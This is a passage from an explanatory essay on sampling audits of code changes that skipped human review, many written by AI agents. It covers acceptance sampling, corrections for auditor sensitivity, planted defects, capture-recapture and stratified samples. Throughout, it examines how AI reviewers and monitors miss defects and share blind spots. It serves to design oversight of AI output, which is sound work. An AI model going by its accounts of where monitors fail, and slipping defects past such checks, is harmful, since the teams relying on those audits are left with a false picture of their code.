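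Acceptance sampling is the branch of industrial quality control that deals with this trade-off. A factory or its customer inspects a random sample from a batch of goods, called a *lot*, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. For the invented team, the lot is a quarter's 2,990 skipped changes. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, describes a plan by its sample size and acceptance number, so the team's plan is (299, 0).

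Designing a plan means choosing two defect rates, each with an associated risk. The *acceptable quality level*, or AQL, is a rate low enough that lots at that level should nearly always pass, and the *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting such a lot. The *lot tolerance percent defective*, or LTPD, is a rate high enough that lots at that level should nearly always fail, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting one. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary values are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's.

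The team's tolerable rate of 1% is its LTPD, with a consumer's risk of 5%. The team has never chosen an AQL, but the (299, 0) plan implies one of about 0.017%, the highest escape rate at which the plan passes 95% of the time. That is one escape in 5,800 skipped changes, or roughly one every two quarters, and few teams could promise that their human reviewers would miss so little.

An *operating characteristic curve* plots a plan's chance of passing against the true defect rate. Here are points from the curves of three plans, all with a 1% bound:

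| True escape rate | 299 audits, none allowed | 473 audits, 1 allowed | 628 audits, 2 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The plans offer the same protection against an escape rate of 1%, and the extra audits mostly reduce false alarms. If the true escape rate is 0.2%, going from 299 audits to 628 cuts the chance of failing from 45% to 13%. Bringing that chance below 5% without weakening the 1% bound takes 913 audits and an acceptance number of 4. If the team accepted the customary consumer's risk of 10%, 667 audits and an acceptance number of 3 would be enough.

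Even the 628-audit plan fails 61% of the time when the true rate is 0.5%, because a sample of a few hundred can't reliably distinguish 0.5% from 1% and the plan prioritizes catching the bad quarter. Whether that is the right priority depends on what happens after a failure. A 45% false-alarm rate may be tolerable if a failure leads to a second look at the triage policy. But if a failure sends 230 changes a week back to human reviewers, the team will probably start looking for reasons to ignore the audit.

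### Tolerable rates in financial auditing

Financial auditors use much the same arithmetic to test whether a company follows its own rules, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. A payment without the approval is a *deviation*. Auditors call the method *attribute sampling*, because each item either has the attribute or doesn't. PCAOB's *AS 2315* is the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its terms correspond fairly closely to the factory ones:

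| Acceptance sampling | Financial auditing | The invented team |
|---|---|---|
| LTPD | Tolerable deviation rate | Tolerable rate, 1% |
| AQL | Expected deviation rate | The rate it expects, perhaps 0.2% |
| Consumer's risk | Risk of assessing control risk too low | Passing when the escape rate is 1%: 5% |
| Producer's risk | Risk of assessing control risk too high | Failing when the escape rate is 0.2%: 45% |

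The AQL corresponds only loosely to the expected rate, because the AQL is a standard that the goods have to meet and the expected rate is a forecast, perhaps based on last year's audit. But they serve the same purpose in choosing a sample size. An auditor who expects some deviations plans a larger sample so that finding a few won't make the audit fail.

The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5%. If a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for one deviation in 60 is 7.7%, so that sample would also fail a strict 95% rule, but the standard allows professional judgement.

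Financial auditors' sample size of 60 is a poor guide for software teams. It works for auditors because they often tolerate deviation rates of 5% or even 10%, and they usually have other evidence about the same accounts. If the invented team audited 60 changes and found no escapes, the upper bound on its escape rate would still be nearly 5%, which could mean more than 140 escapes in a quarter.

Auditors can tolerate such high rates partly because a deviation is not necessarily an error in the accounts. For example, a payment that nobody approved may still be proper. The PCAOB therefore expects misstatements to be rarer than deviations. Misrouting is the counterpart of a deviation in code review, so a team could sensibly tolerate more of it than of escapes, perhaps 3% against 1%. Auditors can test for both deviations and misstatements using the same items, called a *dual-purpose sample*. They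 use the larger of the two sample sizes required and evaluate the two kinds of error separately. The invented team would need 99 clean audits to bound misrouting at 3% and 299 to bound escapes at 1%, so 299 audits cover both.

Another of the standard's rules would work well for code audits. When auditors can't examine a selected item, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, they should ordinarily count it as a deviation. Similarly, a code audit would count a change as an escape if, for example, nobody left on the team understands it well enough to judge it. This is harsh, but it removes the temptation to drop difficult cases from the sample.

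### Applying the factory method to coding agents

Tian Pan's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) proposes that software teams use acceptance sampling on whatever their AI agents produce, including pull requests. Bell Labs statisticians developed the method in the 1920s, when Western Electric was making too much telephone equipment to inspect every piece, and Pan thinks teams with coding agents now have the same problem. The essay cites a finding from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects (20,621 of 33,596) had no recorded review. The paper cautions that maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

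Under the proposal, a lot might be one week's dependency updates from one agent workflow. The team sets an AQL for each kind of output, such as 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. Standard industrial tables supply a sample size and an acceptance number. If the sample fails, people review the rest of the lot and audit the workflow's recent output too. Pan also borrows the factory rules for switching between lighter and heavier inspection.

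The proposal improves on reviewing whatever looks important because it makes a team write down the defect rate it will accept. It also treats a failed sample as evidence about the whole workflow, so the team can't just fix the defects in the sample. But Pan's claim that a flat percentage inspects too much of a small batch and too little of a large one is backwards. By the essay's own figures, a batch of 500 might need a sample of 50 and a batch of 3,200 a sample of 125. A flat 10% would suit the small batch but take 320 from the large one, over two and a half times as many as it needs.

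Building the plan around an AQL is a more serious problem, because an AQL is easy to mistake for an upper bound. The US agricultural sampling rules in *7 CFR Part 43* define it as a quality level at which lots pass about 95% of the time. With Pan's sample of 125 and an AQL of 1%, the acceptance number has to be 3 for lots at 1% to pass that often. A lot in which 3% of the changes are escapes would then pass 48% of the time. A sample with three escapes would pass even though the upper bound on its escape rate is 6%. A manager who set an AQL of 1% to keep escapes below 1% would therefore think the audit was far stricter than it was.

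*Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* (1990) notes that most sampling centres on the acceptable quality level (AQL). It recommends starting from the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad lot, when a lot is a one-off or a defect would be severe. Changes that skipped review and handle payments or personal data seem to fit that description, so a team should start from the escape rate it wants to rule out, then see how many false alarms it can prevent with the audits it has time to do.

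Rejection can also achieve less for merged code changes than for a factory lot. A factory can keep a rejected lot in the warehouse while people inspect it. When a team audits after the merge, reviewing the rest of the lot can find the remaining escapes, but too late to prevent any harm they have already done. Other developers may also have built on the changes by then.

Following Pan's rule on rejected lots is also a lot of work. With an escape rate of 0.2%, the (299, 0) plan fails 45% of the time, and each failure means examining another 2,691 changes. On average, the team would examine about 1,510 changes a quarter, half of everything that skipped review. Auditing 628 changes and allowing two escapes doubles the initial sample but lowers the average to about 940, because the plan fails much less often. A team that intends to follow the rule should therefore start with the larger sample.

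Code changes vary much more than products from a single production run. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that activity and the use of agents differed between repositories by orders of magnitude, so it summarised each repository separately to stop the largest from dominating. If the draw is random, the bound is valid for the average escape rate of the mixture, however varied the changes are, so Pan's claim that mixing workflows in one lot destroys the statistics is too strong. But the average can hide a high rate in one kind of change. Suppose 2,691 of the quarter's skipped changes have an escape rate of 0.2%, and the other 299, which handle stored data, have a rate of 8%. The overall rate is 0.98%, just within what the team tolerates, although 24 of the 29 escapes are in a tenth of the changes. A team that suspects such a difference needs a separate sample for each kind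 of change.

Defects in code can also share a cause. If a coding agent makes the same time-zone mistake in 20 changes in one quarter, a random sample still gives a valid bound for that quarter, because the calculation depends only on the changes being sampled at random. The bound predicts the next quarter poorly, because the agent may repeat the mistake 60 times or not at all.

The count also doesn't reflect severity. A renewal date that is a day early counts the same as a leak of every customer's email address. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge a similar limit in their model, which treats every false claim as equally important. Pan's separate AQLs partly account for severity, but they are hard to enforce for the most severe escapes. Even if no audit finds an escape, ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 audits, or 1,888 if only 2,990 changes skipped review. For changes where one escape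 in a thousand would be too many, having a person review all of them is usually simpler.

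## How many defects does the audit itself miss?

An audit counts the escapes that auditors recognise, which may be far fewer than the escapes they read. If an auditor records the change with the renewal-date bug as sound, the invented team's sample looks clean although it contains an escape.

### From recorded escapes to real ones

*Auditor sensitivity*, written Se, is the chance that an auditor recognises an escape when examining one. *Specificity*, Sp, is the chance that an auditor correctly clears a sound change. If the true escape rate is p, the share of audited changes that auditors record as escapes will on average be

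q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term covers escapes that auditors recognise, and the second covers sound changes that they wrongly record as escapes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how to get from q back to p. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), so

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this *Rogan-Gladen correction* to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the team's auditors record six escapes in 299 audits, or 2.0%, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate is 2.1%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel because about three of the six are false alarms and the auditors missed about three real escapes.

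The formula is undefined when Se equals 1 − Sp, because the denominator is then zero. Such an auditor flags sound changes as often as escapes, so the verdicts carry no information. The correction also often gives negative estimates, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. If the same auditors recorded only two escapes in 299, the corrected rate would be −0.7%, because the sample contained fewer false alarms than average.

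False alarms distort the results most when escapes are rare. At a true rate of 0.2%, these auditors would record about 3.3 escapes a quarter, of which three would be sound changes. A plan that allows no escapes would fail 96% of the time. The simplest remedy is for a second engineer to confirm each recorded escape, ideally by writing a test that fails because of it. This takes little time because there are so few to confirm. Specificity is then close to 100%, and the correction simplifies to p = q / Se.

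With confirmation in place, each audit finds an escape with probability Se × p. The upper bound after a clean sample is therefore the value of p that solves (1 − Se × p)^n = 0.05, which is the earlier formula with p replaced by Se × p.

| Auditor sensitivity | Upper bound after 299 clean audits | Clean audits needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
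| 30% | 3.3% | 998 |

If audits have a sensitivity of 50%, then after a quarter in which they find no escapes, the upper bound is about 60 escapes among the 2,990 skipped changes. Without correcting for sensitivity, it was 30. Lowering the bound back to 1% of skipped changes would take 46 audits a week instead of 23. Spending twice as long on each of the 23 audits would take the same total time, but it would lower the bound as much only if it raised sensitivity from 50% to 100%.

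### What share of defects reviewers find

No one seems to have published measurements of people auditing skipped changes, so the best evidence comes from reviewers who read code with known defects. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, inserted 48 problems into 12 small programs and recruited 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review them. Without AI help, the median review found 50% of the problems and took 37 minutes, not much longer than the invented team's half-hour. Most of the problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code. Functional defects made up only 22% of the problems in the Java programs and 36% in the Python ones. The programs also needed no specialist knowledge. An auditor looking for a billing error in an unfamiliar service could easily do worse.

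*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites an older result from Mozilla as showing that 54% of reviews missed bugs in the commits they approved. This is a share of reviews, and converting it to a share of bugs would require knowing how many bugs each commit contained.

The evidence on AI reviewers is newer and larger. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of them before the merge, and the other half surfaced afterward in a bug report and a fix. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that surfaced after the merge, counting only its top five comments on each change. The lower figure is more relevant to an audit, because those bugs had already got through once. Detection fell by up to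 25.5% on private code from a large company. There, a reader could see only 22.8% of the bugs from the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

In a similar test, Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, found 53% of the bugs in an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent kernel issues, up from the low 30s a couple of months before. Roman Gushchin, a Google engineer, reported these figures in his March 2026 announcement of Sashiko, which Stoakes (2026) quotes in full in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*. The project's documentation, Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, gives 53.6%. The set was drawn from repairs with a "Fixes:" tag, which names the earlier commit that introduced the bug, so every bug in the set had passed human review.

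The test can't measure how often human reviewers miss bugs, because any bug that a kernel reviewer caught before the merge never needed a "Fixes:" tag and so never entered the test. The documentation's argument that Sashiko is in some sense already above human level, since people missed all of these bugs, is therefore unfair to the people. The 53% figure may understate Sashiko's sensitivity to escapes, because Gushchin adds that many of the bugs are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, and a defect that no reader could have spotted isn't an escape.

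Sashiko's false alarm rate is less certain. The documentation puts it "well within" 20%, based on limited manual checks. Stoakes, who maintains part of the kernel, found Sashiko noisier than another set of AI review prompts, and a developer in the same thread guessed that about half of its comments were noise.

These tests all measure whether a reviewer mentions a known bug, but an auditor has to pass or fail each change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for 90 patches to Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. At high effort, the model rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches (55%) and 2 of the 35 correct ones. If the true escape rate were 1%, the invented team's quarterly sample would contain three escapes. An auditor with the model's error rates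 would find one or two of them and wrongly flag about 17 sound changes.

Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes a review tool, acknowledge that for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original bug report may not have asked for the behaviour that the failing test checks. Some of the model's apparent misses may therefore have been correct decisions.

A team that has not measured its audit's sensitivity would do better to assume 50% than 100%. Sensitivity may be higher for serious defects. *CR-Bench* (2026) found that AI reviewers detected high-severity defects significantly more often than milder ones, and Yang and colleagues found the same.

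### Planted defects

A team can test its auditors by planting defects. Someone outside the audit takes sound changes, adds a realistic defect to a copy of each, and mixes the copies into the auditors' queue. Suppose a team plants 40 defects over a quarter, about three a week, and its auditors find 22. Their estimated sensitivity is 55%, so if they find no defects in a random sample of 299 exempted changes, the upper bound on the defect rate is 1.8%.

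Forty defects give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, though. The exact 95% interval for 22 out of 40 is 38% to 71%, and Izbicki and colleagues warn against treating a test's accuracy as known when it was estimated from a sample. A simple and cautious way to allow for this is to split the 5% risk of error equally between the two estimates. At 97.5% confidence each, the clean sample puts the rate of recognisable escapes at no more than 1.23%, and sensitivity is at least 38%. Dividing 1.23% by 38% gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the rate of all escapes. Shortcuts are less reliable. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common intervals for the corrected rate treat sensitivity as known, and the one Rogan and Gladen proposed allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly.

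Planted defects must never reach production. When auditors read changes after the merge, they can work from saved diffs, so the copy with the planted defect can stay in a separate repository that has no route to release. The person who planted the defect should tell the auditor immediately after the verdict, before anyone tries to repair live code that isn't broken. Planted changes also should not be included in the escape count.

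*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of this kind for automated checks. It used 65 planted defects, each in its own copy of the software, and 69 control changes with no planted defect. The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. Controls would also be useful in testing an audit because they measure false alarms, although most objections to these controls were about real weaknesses. The pipeline's AI reviewer rejected 46 of the defects, 44 of them for the planted fault. It helps to record the reason for each rejection, because an auditor who rejects a planted change for an unrelated reason hasn't found the defect.

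This method's weakness is that the result depends largely on which defects are planted. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers detected from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required. One bug calculated an insurance refund from a fixed 365-day year, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the industry's convention. If the invented team planted only textbook slips, such as a loop that stops one item early, its auditors might find nearly all of them and still miss the renewal-date defect. Defects that escaped the team's checks in the past make better models. The team should also run each planted change through triage and discard any that triage would have sent to a human, because an audit only examines changes that triage marked low-risk.

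The 40 defects need to be 40 different ones. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several AI review set-ups three times each on the same eight planted defects. In 21 of the 32 combinations of defect and set-up, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it, so the repeats added little information. Treating each set-up's 24 results as independent made one difference look significant (p = 0.017), but the p-value rose to 0.0625 after Kwon corrected for the repetition. Similarly, showing eight planted defects to five auditors would produce 40 verdicts but test only eight defects.

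### Two auditors on the same changes

*Capture-recapture* needs no planted defects. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. For an audit, two people independently examine the same changes. Suppose the first finds six escapes and the second finds five, with three in common. The second auditor found three of the first one's six, which suggests a sensitivity of 50%. If the second found about half of everything, and found five, there were about ten escapes in all:

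N = 6 × 5 / 3 = 10

Together the auditors found eight different escapes out of an estimated ten, so they missed about two. If this was the hypothetical team's quarterly sample, the escape rate was about 10 in 299, or 3.3%. The first auditor alone would have reported 2.0%.

The estimate depends heavily on how many escapes both auditors find. It would be 15 if they had two in common and 7.5 if they had four. In a quarter when neither auditor finds any, the formula gives no estimate. Reading the whole sample twice also adds about 150 hours a quarter.

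The estimate is too low when both auditors miss the same hard defects. If the sample contained six more escapes like the renewal-date bug, which neither auditor could have recognised, the counts would still be six, five and three, so the formula would still give ten when the true number was 16.

Yang and colleagues' data can show the size of this problem because the total number of known bugs is fixed at 1,000. The human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 can serve as the two auditors. The humans caught 500 bugs before the merge, the model named 719, and 398 were found by both. The researchers chose to take half the bugs from each source, so the 500 doesn't measure human skill. Capture-recapture estimates the total at 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903 bugs, which implies that the two auditors together missed 82. They actually missed 179. The estimate is too low because the bugs that people missed were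 also harder for the model.

### Defects that surface later

Some escapes that auditors miss will show up later as incidents or bug reports, which engineers can trace to the change that caused them. Suppose that over two years the invented team's 2,392 audits record 12 escapes. Engineers later trace fixes to six more changes that the auditors had cleared, each with a defect the auditors should have recognised. The auditors therefore found 12 of 18 known escapes, or 67%.

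That figure is probably too high, since it leaves out escapes that nobody has noticed yet. If only half of the missed escapes have surfaced, the auditors found 12 of 24, and their sensitivity is 50%. The method is also slow because auditors read only a tenth of the skipped changes, so most incidents will trace back to changes they never saw. A team can still use those incidents as realistic test cases by giving the original changes to auditors who don't know what happened.

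Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it is also error-prone. The usual method is to find which earlier change last touched the lines that a fix altered. Yang and colleagues used it to trace their post-merge bugs, and noted that it can wrongly point to a refactor that only moved a faulty line. They then used a language model to check the 1,168 traced pairs, and kept 736. Teams that let refactors skip review should expect many false leads, so someone should read the code before concluding that the audit missed a defect.

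### Deciding what counts as an escape

Auditors can also disagree about what a defect is. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels against seven written rules set beforehand and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, mostly because a test had required a detail that was not in the bug report, and three went from correct to wrong. The original labels came from tests rather than people, but a shift of that size would be much larger than the one to three escapes expected in an audit of 299 changes.

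The invented team's written rule might define an escape as a change that can give a user a wrong result, lose or expose data, or break documented behaviour, where a competent reader could have seen the problem from the diff and the repository at the time. Style doesn't count, and neither does a missing test if the code is right. The requirement that a reader could have seen the problem at the time matters most when a defect has already caused trouble, because almost any bug looks obvious afterwards.

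The audit also needs a rule for grading severity. When Tufano and colleagues asked two experienced developers to grade problems from 1 to 3, their agreement was only 0.315 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their disagreements were mostly between neighbouring grades. Yang and colleagues compared human and AI severity ratings and got a kappa of 0.64, which rose to 0.90 when they merged the grades into two. Two grades are probably enough for an audit, perhaps "severe" for lost or exposed data, wrong charges and outages, and "ordinary" for everything else.

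Two auditors who read mostly sound changes will have a high rate of agreement even if they often disagree about which changes are defective. The pair who found six and five escapes, with three in common, gave the same verdict on 294 of 299 changes (98%), but agreed on only three of the eight changes that either of them flagged. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.54. When auditors disagree, a third person can settle the verdict using the written rule, but the team should keep the original verdicts for capture-recapture, which is meaningless once the auditors have conferred.

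### Hiding the AI's verdict

Auditors should record their verdict before they see anything the AI reviewer wrote about the change. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, some developers started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average had found 42% of the inserted problems. Their final reviews found a median of 50%, the same as reviews written from scratch. They mostly kept to the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviewers who worked alone. The model is now old, but reviewers might well trust a better one more.

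The effect is a particular problem in an audit because an AI reviewer has already approved the changes. Its comments will either praise the code or point to small faults, and both draw the auditor's attention away from defects the AI missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same habit in aviation and other monitoring work, where people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a recommendation when they are asked to decide before seeing it.

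The auditor needs an exported copy of the diff and description, without the pull request's comments, labels or approvals. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review once the human one is finished. The auditor can then add anything it reveals, as long as the team records the two stages separately. Auditors will still know that triage marked every change in the sample low-risk. Planted defects also help keep them looking, because they expect about three a week.

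The copy should also leave out the author's name and job title. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), people reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The seniority label biased their ratings, but the AI label didn't.

### A second model as the auditor

An audit mainly takes engineers' time, so a team may want a different AI model to review the sampled changes instead. The team shouldn't use that model's benchmark score as its sensitivity in the audit, because the first model has already removed the defects it could recognise. Suppose each model misses 40 defects in every 100. If their misses are independent, the second model finds 24 of the 40 that the first missed, or 60%. If both models miss the same 30 defects, the second finds only 10 of the 40, or 25%. If the audit found no defects in a sample of 299 changes, a team that assumed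 60% would calculate an upper bound of 1.7% on the defect rate, when the correct bound was 4.0%.

Models tend to miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five AI reviewers examined 150 code samples. None of the five found anything in 19 of the samples, and adding a second model to the first mostly added false alarms. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on writing code, not reviewing it. Letting the models vote gained less than half of what it would have if their errors had been independent.

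Running more readings catches more defects but also adds false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI auditors on short Python functions that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions, and eight readings caught 30.0%. Twenty readings pooled from three model families caught 48.2%, but they also flagged 36.0% of the correct functions, and a person would have to check each of those.

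AI auditors seem to miss certain kinds of defects. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository. Under a strict matching rule, three AI reviewers recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. People were much better at noticing that something was missing, untrue or out of date. If triage exempts these files from review as documentation, an AI auditor would add very little.

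*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different vendor labels weak evidence that two models' errors are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public code, and recommends measuring the overlap in errors again whenever a model changes. An audit also has reason to remeasure the model's accuracy then, because the Rogan-Gladen correction is unbiased only while a test's accuracy stays constant, as *From case counts to probability sampling* notes. AI reviewers' best detection rate in Yang and colleagues' benchmark rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so an audit that switched models over that period could have recorded about 50% more escapes with no change in the code.

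For now, the estimate should use human auditors' verdicts, though having an AI read every skipped change can help make it more precise. To test a model for this job, a team can plant defects, discard those the triage model catches, and count how many of the rest the candidate model finds.

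## How should the audit be spread over different kinds of change?

The invented team's lottery gives every skipped change the same one-in-ten chance of an audit, so auditors may spend half their time on documentation and tests, where escapes are probably rare. *Stratified sampling* lets the team divide that time differently. The team sorts the skipped changes into groups called *strata*, draws a separate random sample from each, and combines the results in a weighted estimate:

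escape rate = W₁ × x₁/n₁ + W₂ × x₂/n₂ + W₃ × x₃/n₃ + …

For each stratum, W is its share of all skipped changes, n is the number of audits and x is the number of escapes found.

Suppose the auditors find no escapes in 75 low-risk changes, one in 133 medium-risk changes and four in 92 high-risk changes. Dividing 5 by 300 gives 1.7%, which is too high because the team read a larger share of the high-risk changes. If the three strata make up 50%, 40% and 10% of skipped changes, weighting each stratum's escape rate by its share gives 0.4 × 1/133 + 0.1 × 4/92, or 0.74%. That is about 22 escapes in the quarter's 2,990 skipped changes.

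### Choosing the strata

The team has to be able to assign every skipped change, audited or not, to exactly one stratum. Type of change is the easiest basis because triage already checks it, but it is a crude guide to risk. For example, instruction files for coding agents may count as documentation, yet a mistake in one can affect every change an agent writes afterwards.

Sorting changes by part of the codebase lets the team give billing changes to auditors who know billing. Sorting by authoring agent or model version keeps a new model's audit results from being averaged with its predecessor's. However, a version that arrives in week 11 will have few changes to audit.

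Closeness to the triage cut-off is probably the best guide to risk, but measuring it requires a score. Meta's Diff Risk Score ranks changes, so its engineers could pick out the exempted changes nearest the cut-off. Vercel's classifier returns only HIGH or LOW. A team with a classifier like that could run it several times on each change and treat mixed results as a sign that the change is near the cut-off. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) also forms strata from an AI rater's own scores, because the rater's accuracy often varies with the kind of prediction it makes.

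Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much such strata help when people judge language model output. In eight comparisons of human preferences, leaving out the score strata raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62% for the same number of human judgements. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the strata stopped helping, so the benefit came from the information in the scores.

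Combining several properties soon produces too many strata. Three types of change, four parts of the codebase and three agents make 36 strata, which leaves about eight audits for each. Liu and colleagues had this problem when they spread 100 judgements over 40 strata, 30 of which got only two each. Halving the number of score groups gave a more accurate estimate.

### Three ways to divide 300 audits

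Suppose the team uses three strata and rounds its 299 audits up to 300. Changes near the cut-off form one stratum, whatever their type, and the remaining changes are split by type into the other two. The escape rates in this example are invented.

| Stratum | Skipped changes | Escape rate | Escapes | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and tests | 1,495 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 150 | 75 |
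| Interface changes and refactors | 1,196 | 0.5% | 6 | 120 | 133 |
| Near the cut-off | 299 | 4% | 12 | 30 | 92 |
| All | 2,990 | 0.65% | 19.4 | 300 | 300 |

A simple random sample is drawn without regard to the strata. Its estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the overall escape rate of 0.65% and n is the number of changes sampled. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.46 percentage points.

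*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the audits as it has of the skipped changes. This lowers the variance by only 2%, because it fixes only the mix of strata in the sample. Most of the uncertainty comes from whether the sample happens to include the few escapes within each stratum. Stratifying helped Liu and colleagues more because the outcomes they measured were common and differed widely between strata.

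*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman developed in 1934, gives more audits to strata that are large or have more variable results. For a yes-or-no result, the number of audits in a stratum is proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p))

where p is now the escape rate in that stratum. For the three strata, this works out at 0.0158, 0.0282 and 0.0196, and dividing 300 audits in those proportions gives 75, 133 and 92. The standard error falls to 0.37 points and the variance is 37% lower than for a simple random sample. The team would need about 480 randomly chosen audits to get the same precision. Auditors would also expect to find 4.4 escapes instead of two, which gives the engineers more to learn from.

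Audit rates under Neyman allocation vary less between strata than escape rates do, because they are proportional to roughly the square root of the escape rate. A change near the cut-off is 40 times as likely to be an escape as a documentation edit is, but only about six times as likely to be audited. If audits take longer in some strata than in others, the team should also divide each stratum's figure by the square root of its time per audit.

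### When the guessed rates are wrong

Neyman allocation depends on escape rates that the team doesn't know. The next table shows the variance if the team keeps the same allocation but the true rates differ from the ones it assumed. The variances in each row are scaled so that a simple random sample of 300 has a variance of 100. The last column uses an allocation halfway between proportional and Neyman, with 112, 127 and 61 audits.

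| True escape rates | Proportional | Neyman, from the guesses | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| As guessed | 98 | 63 | 69 |
| Near the cut-off, 2% instead of 4% | 99 | 77 | 78 |
| Documentation and tests, 1% instead of 0.1% | 99 | 119 | 96 |
| 0.65% in every stratum | 100 | 139 | 110 |

Overestimating the risk near the cut-off does little harm. Underestimating the risk in documentation and tests is worse, because each escape found there represents about 20 skipped changes, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. The halfway allocation keeps most of the benefit when the guesses are right and loses much less when they are wrong, so it seems the better choice for a team with little evidence about its rates.

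Liu and colleagues found similar risks in a test on 19 question-answering systems. They allocated human judgements according to an automatic scorer's uncertainty. The effect on the mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scorer's probabilities for one stratum were nearly certain, so the method cut that stratum from 25 judgements to five, although people rejected 23% of its answers. Making the scorer's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests. A triage model that gives its LOW labels very high confidence could mislead an audit in the same way.

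The team could learn the rates as it goes. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* describes designs that estimate the rates from a pilot and use them to plan the rest of the sample. A pilot works less well when escapes are rare, because even 300 random audits would find only about two. Pooling several quarters' results to plan the next quarter is safer. Changing the allocation midway through a quarter can bias the estimate if the team then combines all the results. When Liu and colleagues combined pilot and later judgements in the ordinary way, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

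### Upper bounds from a stratified sample

Neyman allocation makes the estimate more precise but can raise the upper bound. Suppose 300 audits find no escapes. A simple random or proportional sample would give an upper bound of 1.0%. With Neyman allocation, 75 of those audits cover documentation and tests, so the escape rate in that stratum could be as high as 3.9%. The stratum contains half of all skipped changes, so the overall rate could be 2.0% even if the other strata contained no escapes.

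A team that applied the rule of three to all 300 audits would therefore report half the correct bound. Ashley, Lee and Barden describe the same problem at the US Government Accountability Office in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*. They simulated samples in which a stratum with 5% of the transactions received half the audits. When a sample contained no errors, a common method treated it as a simple random sample and produced intervals that were too narrow.

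*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* compares three valid ways to combine strata. Applied to the 300 clean audits, they give very different bounds:

| Method | How it works | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wendell and Schmee | Finds the split of escapes among strata that would make so low an estimate most likely, and rules out a total only if that chance is below 5% | 2.0% |
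| Fisher's combination | Calculates a p-value for each stratum, combines them, and also uses the least favourable split | 4.0% |
| Wright | Bounds each stratum at a higher confidence, here 98.3%, and adds the weighted bounds | 4.3% |

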